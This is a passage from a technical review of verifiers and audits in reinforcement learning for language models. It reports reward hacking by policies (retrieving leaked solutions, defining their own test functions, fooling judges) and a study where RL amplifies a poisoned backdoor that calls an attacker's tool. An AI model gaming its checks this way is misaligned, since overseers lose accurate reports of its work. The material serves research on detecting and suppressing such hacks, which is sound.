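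Conversely, a verifier's errors can be few but concentrated where the policy gets its rewards. In the MBPP runs, about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program contained no program that passed the larger suite. All of the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the larger suite would have rejected.

### Spending more on checks as the policy improves

The opposite strategy is to strengthen checks as training proceeds, partly because wrong programs may fail on fewer inputs as the policy improves. Suppose that early in training, a typical wrong program fails on 20% of inputs, so it passes ten independent tests 11% of the time. If the policy improves until its wrong programs fail on only 1% of inputs, they pass ten tests 90% of the time. Keeping the rate at 11% would take about 220 tests. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests in training than in evaluation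 to save time, but a developer could also use the same generators to start with a few tests and add more later.

Judges face a similar problem. Zhang asked frontier models to tell correct programs from wrong ones without running them, using only programs that had passed the MBPP tests. Each score is the chance that the judge rates a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on programs from a small policy but 0.62 on programs it had written itself. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 and 0.64.

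The two models did about equally badly when they judged each other's programs, which suggests that the programs were harder to judge and that neither model was favouring its own work. The comparison isn't exact, because the small policy and the frontier models failed on different tasks. But it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss more errors in the work of stronger models, so a judge that is good enough at the start of training may be too weak by the end.

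*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as a coding agent improves, because tests and judges capture only part of what the user wants and a stronger agent finds more ways to satisfy them without doing the task. According to the paper, a verifier should be practical to run at training scale, reflect what the user wants and withstand optimisation, but most current methods meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are practical at that scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are also practical and cover more, but they are easy to exploit. Human experts are too expensive to use at scale.

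The team's own training on software repair shows why a verifier might need repeated improvement. They had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, 4.3% of rollouts retrieved material containing the solution, and those passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Tests of the final code alone can't distinguish these rollouts from honest repairs. The team therefore added a judge that filters out tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests, and a monitor that looks for suspicious actions by the agent.

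With both in place, the rate of hacked solutions across three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If the two rates add up to the total pass rate, that total fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and a developer who saw only the total would have concluded that the stronger checks had made the agent worse.

For web pages, the team replaced a judge that read the source code with one that operated the page in a browser. Policies could raise their scores with the first judge by writing longer code, but the browser-based judge was harder to exploit this way.

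These results support adding checks when a policy finds a new loophole, but they don't prove that every fixed verifier eventually fails. An exact arithmetic checker, for example, gives a better policy nothing to exploit. The argument applies to tasks where the check covers only part of the goal, and verification for those tasks may need more compute as training continues. A developer who starts with the adequate check that uses the least compute would then need to keep testing whether it is still adequate.

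## Checking only some outputs thoroughly

A developer can also run a weak verifier on every rollout and a strong one on a selection. In an audit, the strong verifier rechecks rollouts that the weak one accepted, while other designs recheck rejected ones. In both cases, the developer has to decide which rollouts to recheck and how the strong verifier's verdict should change the update.

### Why the weak verifier's records are not enough

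The training log alone can't show whether any hacks exist, as Moya and colleagues proved in the work described earlier, although searching it would take less compute than checking outputs thoroughly. They compare two worlds with the same prompts, policy, verifier and random numbers. In one world every accepted rollout is correct, and in the other some are hacks. Training uses only the weak verifier's verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and produces the same log. A monitor that reads only the log will raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

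Knowing that some accepted rollouts are hacks doesn't reveal which ones. Any accepted rollout could be correct in one world and a hack in another, even if both worlds contain hacks and leave the same record. Swapping the correct rollouts and the hacks doesn't change the record, so a correction based on the record that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct rollouts rarer in the other. This also applies to penalties for drifting from a reference model, because they use only the policy and the verifier.

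The proofs assume that the weak verifier accepts every correct rollout, although allowing false negatives would only add to the uncertainty. More importantly, they require the guarantee to hold for every definition of correctness that fits the verdicts. Knowledge of the task can rule out some of these definitions. In the earlier example, four tests accepted a function that calls every odd number prime. The verdicts don't show that the function is wrong, but a monitor that reads the code and knows that 9 isn't prime can reject it. Monitors can therefore work, but only by using information about correctness that the weak verifier lacks.

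### Steering the update with audits

Moya and colleagues get this information by auditing a random share of the accepted rollouts. They use the hacks they find to estimate which change to the policy's weights would make hacks more likely. They remove any part of this change that points along the ordinary reward update, then move the weights in the direction opposite to what remains.

Removing that part keeps the acceptance rate growing as fast as before, at least for very small updates. If the weak verifier accepts every correct rollout, the accepted rollouts are all either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct rollouts. In a simulation without this step, the correction at first made both hacks and correct rollouts rarer.

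The team tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the team audited every accepted rollout, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. These are averages over five runs.

The theory guarantees an improvement only while the correction outweighs the pressure towards hacks, and sparse audits give a noisy estimate of the direction. The test also used a tiny model on an artificial task. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the original method to a 3-billion-parameter model. The policy collapsed within one training step, and they had to adapt the method to their optimiser.

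### What reward a caught hack should receive

The main method in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* changes only the rewards. The weak verifier gives a reward of *a* to rollouts it accepts and *b* to rollouts it rejects. When an audit exposes a hack, the obvious choice is to give it *b*, like any other failure, as *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does for coding agents. If every pass in a group turns out to be a hack, this leaves the group with no passes, and the training code drops it.

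Li and colleagues instead use a penalty of 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is −1. The table shows the resulting advantages in two groups of eight when every accepted rollout is audited.

| Group | Rollout | No audit | Caught hacks get 0 | Caught hacks get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hacks, 6 failures | Hack | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| | Failure | −0.58 | 0 | +0.58 |
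| 1 correct, 2 hacks, 5 failures | Correct | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1.88 |
| | Hack | +1.29 | −0.38 | −1.46 |
| | Failure | −0.77 | −0.38 | +0.21 |

In the first group, giving the hacks a reward of 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the group contributes nothing to the update. With the penalty, the hacks get −1 and the failures get 0. The mean is then −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, as in the unaudited group, so every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. In the second group, a reward of 0 is enough to discourage the hacks, because they now score worse than the correct rollout.

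The difference matters when the budget leaves some hacks unaudited. Suppose all the hacks are in groups like the first one and the developer audits a random third of these groups. If audited hacks get a reward of 0, hacks still have an average advantage of +1.15, because the audited groups don't offset the others. With the penalty, the average falls to +0.58. The average becomes negative only when the developer audits more than half of the groups, so a stronger penalty alone doesn't make a small random audit discourage hacking.

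The size of the penalty matters less in standard GRPO. It divides by the standard deviation, so any reward below *b* reverses the advantages in a group whose passes are all hacks. In one run, a penalty a tenth as large also suppressed hacking. In variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, a smaller penalty discourages hacking less.

### Which rollouts to audit

A pass gets a larger advantage when fewer outputs in its group pass, so audits are most valuable in groups with few passes. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of +3.87, while each of eight passes has an advantage of +1. Suppose a developer can run only eight audits and all the passes are hacks. Auditing eight groups with one pass each changes the hacks' total advantage by 62, compared with 16 for auditing one group with eight passes.

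Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order of their number of passes, starting with the fewest, until they have used up a budget set as a fraction of the accepted rollouts. They prove that, among methods that choose whole groups by pass count and use a fixed penalty, this order leaves hacks with the least total advantage. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in groups with more passes, which could be false if hacks are concentrated in those groups. They tested the order on 72 sets of rollouts, scoring each in two ways, and it was optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to optimal in the rest.

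Targeting also helped in a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which policies learned from their own majority votes. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Results on LeetCode and Countdown-Code

Li and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. The first uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. The policy can cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader runs, while the strong verifier runs the real tests. The second is Countdown-Code, the number puzzle described earlier, which can be checked exactly. Each run lasted 40 steps and began with a policy that was already hacking in about a quarter of its rollouts.

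The table shows the results on LeetCode with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy. Each range comes from three runs.

| Accepted rollouts audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 53% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | Penalty | 46–56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | Penalty | 36–52% |
| A third, in whole groups with the fewest passes first | Penalty | Near zero |
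| 8 random groups per step | Ordinary failure | 42% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | Ordinary failure | 46% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | Penalty | 0.04% |
| All | Ordinary failure | 1–21% |
| All | Penalty | Near zero |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes and applying the penalty nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing those groups without the penalty failed, as did auditing random groups with it. The successful runs used about half as many audits as the runs with random groups, because fewer rollouts were accepted as hacking declined.

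Even auditing every accepted rollout didn't reliably stop hacking when caught hacks counted as ordinary failures. One likely reason is that a program can define its own test function and still pass the real tests. The strong verifier correctly accepts such a program, so training reinforces the habit that produces hacks. When caught hacks received an extra penalty and the team audited the groups with the fewest passes first, under 0.4% of rollouts defined their own tests at the end of training, compared with 84–95% when the team audited random groups.

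The policies trained with random group audits also hacked on 49–62% of their answers to held-out programming problems, compared with at most 0.3% for those trained with the better method. The two methods did not detectably differ in the share of these problems that their policies actually solved.

On Countdown-Code, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a budget to audit 28% of accepted rollouts. In a single comparison, the final hacking rate was 0.08% when they audited the groups with the fewest passes first and 50% when they chose groups at random. The first approach also produced a model that solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems. Compared with a full audit that used the same penalty, the partial audit used 28% as many audits, and the resulting model's accuracy was 2.1 points lower in one run, equal in another and 2.2 points higher in a third.

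On LeetCode, auditing 20% of accepted rollouts was enough to suppress hacking in both runs, but auditing 10% left hacking at 40% and 45%. At 10%, a much heavier penalty suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned. Multiplying the changes in the audited groups' advantages by about three worked at 10%, though only in one run.

A developer can partly predict whether a budget will be enough. Before training, Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts and calculated the total advantage that hacks would receive under each audit method. They predicted that hacking would nearly disappear if the total was negative. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The sign of the total was a better guide than its size. One audit rule produced a more negative total than auditing the fewest passes first, but left more hacking.

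These experiments are short, use small models and begin after hacking has appeared, so they don't show whether hacking would return in a longer run. The strong verifiers also needed little enough compute to run on every output. This made controlled comparisons possible, but the experiments didn't test a verifier that needs too much compute for that.

### Why an unbiased correction can train worse

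Auditing only the groups with the fewest passes gives a biased update, because it never corrects hacks in most of the other groups. The standard statistical remedy is to audit at random and scale up each correction to account for the cases that weren't audited. If the chance of an audit is 28%, the developer divides each correction by 0.28. The average update is then the same as with a full audit.

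This remedy conflicts with GRPO's normalisation when it is applied to individual rewards. On Countdown-Code, an accepted rollout earns 1.2, a rejected one 0.2 and a caught hack −0.8. Scaling changes the reward for a caught hack to 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one of the hacks. The extreme reward raises the group's standard deviation, so the caught hack gets an advantage of −2.59, the three uncaught hacks get +0.63 each and the failures get only +0.18 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the hacks in this group still have a slightly positive advantage. In one run with this set-up, hacking levelled off at 19%.

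Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update is correct, and hacking fell below 1% in all three runs. Yet accuracy on held-out problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with the fewest-passes method. Part of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit, but the policies were also less accurate on the answers they finished.

Another version corrects a whole group's advantages after normalisation. It comes from *Audit the group, not the patch*, a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. In the first group of the earlier table, a full audit with the penalty changes a hack's advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. With a 28% chance of an audit, the hack keeps its +1.73 72% of the time and gets −10.6 otherwise. The average is −1.73, as intended, but no single update is close to it. On Countdown-Code, this method also reduced hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but its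 accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points below that of the fewest-passes method.

The full audit has the same average update as the group correction, yet its accuracy stayed within about two points of the fewest-passes method, so the average update can't explain the loss. The loss must come from the randomness of the corrections or from which groups received the audits. Common optimisers adapt their step size to recent gradients and clip large ones, so large swings don't simply average out. Li and colleagues haven't established which part of the randomness causes the loss.

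Li and colleagues advise concentrating audits on groups with fewer passes, because they want to prevent the strongest reinforcement of hacks. They report that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman recommend the opposite. Sakib's team studied fixed records of coding agents without training a policy, and wanted to estimate the signal a full audit would give with as little variance as possible. Skipping a group with many passes makes that estimate more uncertain, because more of its verdicts could change.

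The two aims don't always conflict. In a further run on Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues kept the group correction but chose the audit probabilities to reduce its variance, which made them higher for groups with fewer passes. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of the fewest-passes method. But setting the probabilities took 5,250 audits beforehand, compared with 1,498 during training.

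The unbiased group correction also has an advantage when the budget is very small. On LeetCode with 10% of accepted rollouts audited, it reduced hacking to 0.8% in a single run, while the fewest-passes method failed in both of its runs. Its held-out accuracy was about the same, though accuracy on LeetCode hardly changed even when hacking was widespread. The better method may therefore depend on the budget and the task.

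### Using a perfect verifier on some steps

A developer can also alternate between verifiers over time. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays but did not stop the collapse. Stopping it required a perfect verifier on every other step.

In most cases the policies kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then accepted every rollout, so the steps that used it gave no training signal, and only the steps that used the perfect verifier improved the policy.

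This makes the savings smaller than they seem. If one step in ten uses the perfect verifier, a 500-step run contains only 50 such steps. Once the faulty verifier accepts everything, the other 450 steps still use compute to generate rollouts but teach the policy almost nothing. After that, a shorter run that used the perfect verifier on every step would teach the policy about as much with less compute. Alternating is therefore most useful early in training, before the policy has fully learned the trigger.

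### Rechecking rejected answers

The methods so far recheck accepted rollouts to find false positives. Answer matchers mostly make false-negative errors, so for mathematics it can make sense to recheck rejected answers. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck every answer the matcher rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. They also report that Huang and colleagues' combination of a matcher and a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

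The second model can do this without checking every rejected answer. In Cai and colleagues' forward correction, described earlier, a small verifier rechecks only about 10% of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment where the matcher rejected certain answer formats, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With ordinary verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

On hard problems, rechecking rejected rollouts takes much more compute than auditing accepted ones. If the weak verifier accepts 10% of a batch of 1,024 rollouts, auditing every accepted rollout means checking about 102, while rechecking every rejected one means checking about 922. Rechecking rejections can therefore take nearly as much compute as running the second verifier on the whole batch.

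Rechecking rejections can also introduce false positives. Suppose a matcher accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and a second model rechecks the rejected answers, accepting 59% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Together they accept about 94% of correct answers. But if only 1% of 10,000 rollouts are correct, they accept 94 correct answers and 198 wrong ones. The share of rewards that go to correct answers falls from 100% to 32%.

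Gupta and Joshi found no published false-positive rate for the model in *TinyV*. They also describe a run in which Huang and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from a fine-tuned model that writes out its judgments. At about step 450, those rewards began to diverge from the true reward. In the same study, a verifier that classifies answers without writing anything was not hacked.

### Accepting, appealing or abstaining

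When a verdict is uncertain, a developer can also exclude the rollout from the update. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this option with a second check. Each proposed update gets a score based on the first verifier's confidence and other signals. Training accepts updates with high scores. If the score is in a middle range, a second verifier checks the update, and training accepts it only if that verifier agrees with enough confidence. Training drops all other updates, including those that need a second check after the budget has run out.

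Hu and colleagues also provide a statistical certificate that limits the risk of harmful updates, which push the policy in the opposite direction from a correct verdict. They fix a list of candidate rules, run each rule on a separate set of examples and record its decisions. Only then do they reveal the correct labels. Let *H* be the share of examples on which a rule accepts a harmful update, *C* the share on which it accepts any update, and ρ the highest tolerable risk among accepted updates. With *m* candidate rules and *n* examples, a rule meets the risk limit if

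$$H - \rho\,C + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3m/\delta)}{2n}} \le 0$$

where δ is the chance that the certificate is wrong. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The rule must also accept enough updates and make few enough appeals. If no rule qualifies, training accepts nothing.

The table shows the main results for an 800-million-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K, with a risk limit of 8%.

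| Method | Accuracy | Updates accepted | Harmful among accepted | Relative verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 70.5% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Accept a random selection | 69.8% | 41% | 9.6% | 1.01 |
| Certified rule without appeals | 73.2% | 32% | 7.5% | 1.04 |
| Certified rule with appeals | 74.1% | 41% | 7.0% | 1.16 |
| Second verifier on every update | 73.5% | 74% | 6.7% | 1.38 |

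The rule for choosing which updates to accept gained 2.7 points on its own, and appeals added another 0.9. In tests with several kinds of verifier error, the actual risk stayed within the certified limit in 57 of 60 runs.

A certificate can require a lot of labelled data. If a rule has a true risk of 7.0% and 41% of updates are accepted, certifying an 8% limit would take roughly 110,000 labelled examples, even with a δ of 5% and only one candidate rule. A rule with a much lower risk would need far fewer.

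The certificate also stops being valid when the policy, verifier or task changes. When Hu and colleagues moved to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the old certificate's rule had a risk of 10.7%, well above the limit. Recalibrating on the new task lowered the risk to 7.4%. On GSM8K, renewing the certificate every time the policy generated new rollouts gave an accuracy of 75.3% at 1.47 times the basic cost. Renewing it less often gave 74.9% at 1.25 times the basic cost.

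The limit applies to individual updates, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is safe. It also treats every harmful update alike. If the remaining 7% all reward the same trick, the policy can learn that trick even though the certificate still holds.

### When the strong verifier is wrong

All these methods depend on a second source of information that is more reliable than the first. Li and colleagues assume that their strong verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. These assumptions were reasonable for a number puzzle with an exact check, but many real tasks have no such check. For example, the full test suite for a software repair may accept wrong patches.

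If the strong verifier misses some kinds of hack, audits can push the policy towards them, because they escape the penalty. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to produce answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, which the researchers had used as their standard of quality. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark this way. The certified rules that Khosravi and Huo propose for deployed models similarly control only the failures that the verifier can recognise.

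False negatives in the strong verifier are also more harmful when caught hacks receive a penalty. Suppose only one rollout in a group of eight passes, and it is correct, but the strong verifier rejects it. Treating it as an ordinary failure reduces its advantage from +2.65 to zero. With the penalty, its advantage becomes −2.65, so training discourages the only correct solution.

Auditing groups with few passes makes this more likely, because those groups often come from hard problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, judges without an answer key rejected 49% of correct solutions on the hardest problems. If an auditing judge rejected correct solutions at that rate, the only correct rollout in a group would have an average advantage of just +0.05 with the penalty, compared with +1.35 if rejected rollouts counted as ordinary failures. Before using the penalty with an imperfect judge, a developer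 would need to measure how often that judge rejects correct solutions in the groups it will audit.

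## What weaker verification does to rare and severe failures

Using less compute for verification can make the worst outcomes worse even if average accuracy stays the same. These outcomes can occur at three levels. First, a whole training run can fail. In one case, five of ten runs with the same judge and settings collapsed. Second, a run can succeed on average but leave the policy very bad at one type of problem. Third, a policy that does well on every type of problem can still produce a harmful output once in many thousands of attempts.

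Measuring the first level takes several runs with different random seeds, and the second takes separate scores for each type of problem. The third takes either a very large number of outputs or a statistical shortcut.

Losses on one type of problem are easy to miss. If 5% of problems are of one type and accuracy on them falls from 80% to zero, a rise from 80% to 84.2% on the rest keeps the average at 80%. The loss may also be in a subject other than the one used for training. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics without correcting for the verifier's errors, its score on a set of school science questions fell 30 points, from 73.9 to 43.9, according to Gupta and Joshi.

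The effect of reducing verification compute on these failures is mostly inferred. The inference combines evidence that checks that use less compute miss more failures with evidence that training makes the missed failures more common.

### Averaging the worst cases

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst share α of cases. For *n* cases with losses *L* sorted from largest to smallest, and αn a whole number, it is

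$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} L_{(i)}$$

Suppose one training method produces ten runs with 80% accuracy each, and another produces nine runs with 88% accuracy and one with 8%. The loss here is the error rate.

| | Ten runs at 80% | Nine at 88%, one at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Median accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Average error rate, worst half of runs | 20% | 28% |
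| Average error rate, worst 20% of runs | 20% | 52% |
| Average error rate, worst 10% of runs | 20% | 92% |

A developer who trains once with each method will usually prefer the second. If each run of the second method has a 10% chance of collapse, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and a developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse. Experiments on verifiers typically use one to five runs per setting, so they can easily miss a risk of this size.

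When harmful outputs are rare, the average damage among the worst outputs depends heavily on the share of outputs included. If one output in 10,000 does 10,000 units of damage and the others do none, the average is 1 unit across all outputs, 100 across the worst 1%, and 10,000 across the worst 0.01%.

Chance can also produce a low worst-case score. Suppose a test has 20 types of problem with 50 problems each, and the policy's true accuracy is 80% on all of them. The lowest of the 20 scores will still be about 69% on average. A developer should retest the low-scoring type on new problems before concluding that a verifier using less compute has lowered the policy's accuracy on it.

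### What a partial audit misses

Suppose a weak verifier accepts 50,000 rollouts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a severe failure. If a perfect auditor checks all of them, the failure escapes notice only if it never occurs, which has a probability of

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

If the auditor checks a random 10%, the exponent is 5,000 and the probability is 61%. The same reduction in checking does much less harm to an estimate of average accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error grows by a factor of √10, from 0.18 to 0.57 percentage points.

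| Share audited | Chance of finding no failure | Standard error of average accuracy | Highest plausible failure rate if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.18 points | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.25 points | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 37% | 0.40 points | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.57 points | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 1.8 points | 60 in 10,000 |

The last column uses the standard rule that if *m* random audits find no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*m*. After a 10% audit that finds no severe failures, the 50,000 rollouts could still contain about 30.

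These figures assume a perfect auditor. If the auditor recognises only half of the failures, a full audit finds no failures 8% of the time and a 10% audit finds none 78% of the time. An auditor that shares the weak verifier's blind spot will never find the failure, however many rollouts it checks. If the auditor wrongly flags 0.1% of sound rollouts, a full audit will produce about 50 false alarms alongside five real failures, and someone will have to separate the two.

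Clustering makes failures harder to detect if the developer audits whole groups. Suppose five failures occur. A 10% audit of individual rollouts finds at least one 41% of the time. But if all five are in the same group and the developer audits 10% of groups, the chance is 10%.

Auditing the rollouts most likely to contain failures helps much more than slightly enlarging a random sample. If a low-compute screen can pick out a tenth of the rollouts that contains half of the failures, auditing that tenth finds at least one failure 92% of the time. However, finding no failures there is little evidence about the other nine tenths, so the 3/*m* rule no longer applies to the whole set.

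### How training makes rare behaviour common

An audit measures a failure's rate at one moment, and reinforcement learning can change that rate quickly. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. The attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases after this fine-tuning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those used in training and in 13–30% on held-out tests.

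The behaviour spread because the tool could return correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Running more tests wouldn't help, because an outcome verifier is correct to accept those answers. Detecting the behaviour would require checking how the policy got the answer. Model-based auditors did this badly, with a precision of 4.5%, so about 95 of every 100 alarms were false.

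A behaviour can spread without causing passes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a simple simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on the action's quality, but GRPO still made a trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. The paper analyses this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success.

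A weaker verifier can change the sign of the correlation between a failure and acceptance. Suppose 1% of rollouts skip a safety check. A strict verifier accepts 40% of these and 48% of the others, so training discourages the omission. A weak verifier accepts 60% of the rollouts that skip the check and 50% of the others, so training encourages it. At first, the omission raises the overall acceptance rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice on a learning curve.

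### Why strong selection depends on very rare false positives

Youden's J describes a verifier at a single setting. Reward models and many judges give a score, and the developer sets the threshold for passing. Raising this threshold makes the verifier accept fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer correct ones. The verifier's ROC curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted, *T*, against the share of wrong outputs accepted, *F*, at each threshold.

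Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this curve to analyse a simple way of selecting outputs from a finished model. The model keeps generating until the verifier accepts an output. If a share π of its outputs are correct, the accuracy of the accepted ones is

$$A = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time, and two verifiers perform identically at an ordinary threshold but differently at a strict one.

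| Verifier and threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Outputs generated per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, ordinary | 90% | 10% | 50% | 6 |
| First, strict | 50% | 0.5% | 92% | 18 |
| Second, strict | 45% | 5% | 50% | 11 |

With the second verifier, a stricter threshold doubles the computation and gains nothing, because it removes correct and wrong outputs in equal proportion. As the threshold becomes very strict, accuracy approaches

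$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

where *T*′(0) is the slope of the ROC curve at its origin. The slope is 100 for the first verifier and 9 for the second. (If a verifier can accept some correct outputs and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.) Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs has the same limit.

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracies measured up to a given amount of compute don't determine this limit, which could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. If the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy can't fall below its present level, but it could still stop improving or rise to 100%. In one of their experiments, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy on GSM8K when the generating model made few attempts per question, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of attempts grew. A developer who ran only a small trial could therefore have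 concluded that the smaller verifier was good enough.

Measuring the slope directly takes a lot of labelled data, because small tests can't distinguish between very low false-positive rates.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that if a system draws *N* outputs and the average false-positive rate is *f*, false positives can lower its success rate by at most *N* × *f*. With a rate of 0.1% and ten outputs, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 outputs, the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

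These results are about selecting outputs, but Dorner and colleagues prove a connection to training. Suppose a verifier accepts a fixed set of outputs, and training maximises the verifier's reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty's weight approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to the accepted outputs. Its accuracy is therefore the share of the starting model's accepted outputs that are correct, which is 50% at the ordinary threshold in the table.

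Rad and colleagues' theory predicts better results whenever *J* is positive, because it assumes the verifier makes new random errors at each check. Here the errors repeat, so training does not favor a correct output over a wrong one that always passes. Real training might end with more or fewer hacks than this limit suggests, because any mixture of accepted outputs earns the full reward.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula in which the gap to a perfect verifier shrinks in proportion to *J*. But the formula also divides *J* by the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, which depends on which errors the verifier makes. On the problem in the table, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones falls 50 points short of a perfect verifier. A second verifier, which accepts 80% of correct outputs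 and no wrong ones, has the same *J* of 0.8 and no gap, but it needs about twice as many attempts as the first.

A long training run resembles selecting from a very large number of outputs, so an error rate too low to matter in a hundred rollouts could matter a great deal in a hundred thousand.

### Rewards with no upper limit

A pass/fail reward limits how much a single false positive can contribute. A learned reward model may have no such limit, and one absurdly high score can then outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty protects against this. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

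One analysis models the reward as the true quality of an output plus an error. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output whose reward is far too high because of an error. Suppose that, with probability 10/*t*, it chooses an output with a reward above *t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table compares the resulting KL divergence, which the penalty is based on, under two assumptions about the starting model.

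| Threshold *t* | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the starting probability is 1/*t*² (heavy tail) | KL if it is e<sup>−*t*</sup> (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the policy can make the extreme outputs rarer and more extreme, and the penalty approaches zero. Average true quality stays close to that of the starting model because the policy has hardly changed. If the error has a light tail, the penalty doesn't shrink. If the light-tailed error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

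Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

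A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million outputs, and the models are now old. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so a light tail alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the bad policy. The authors think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing. In its strict form, the effect requires an unbounded reward, so it doesn't apply to pass/fail verifiers. It matters more for rewards such as the unbounded sum of step scores that once gave a response 146 points, although that score came from padding rather than a single extreme step score.

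### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

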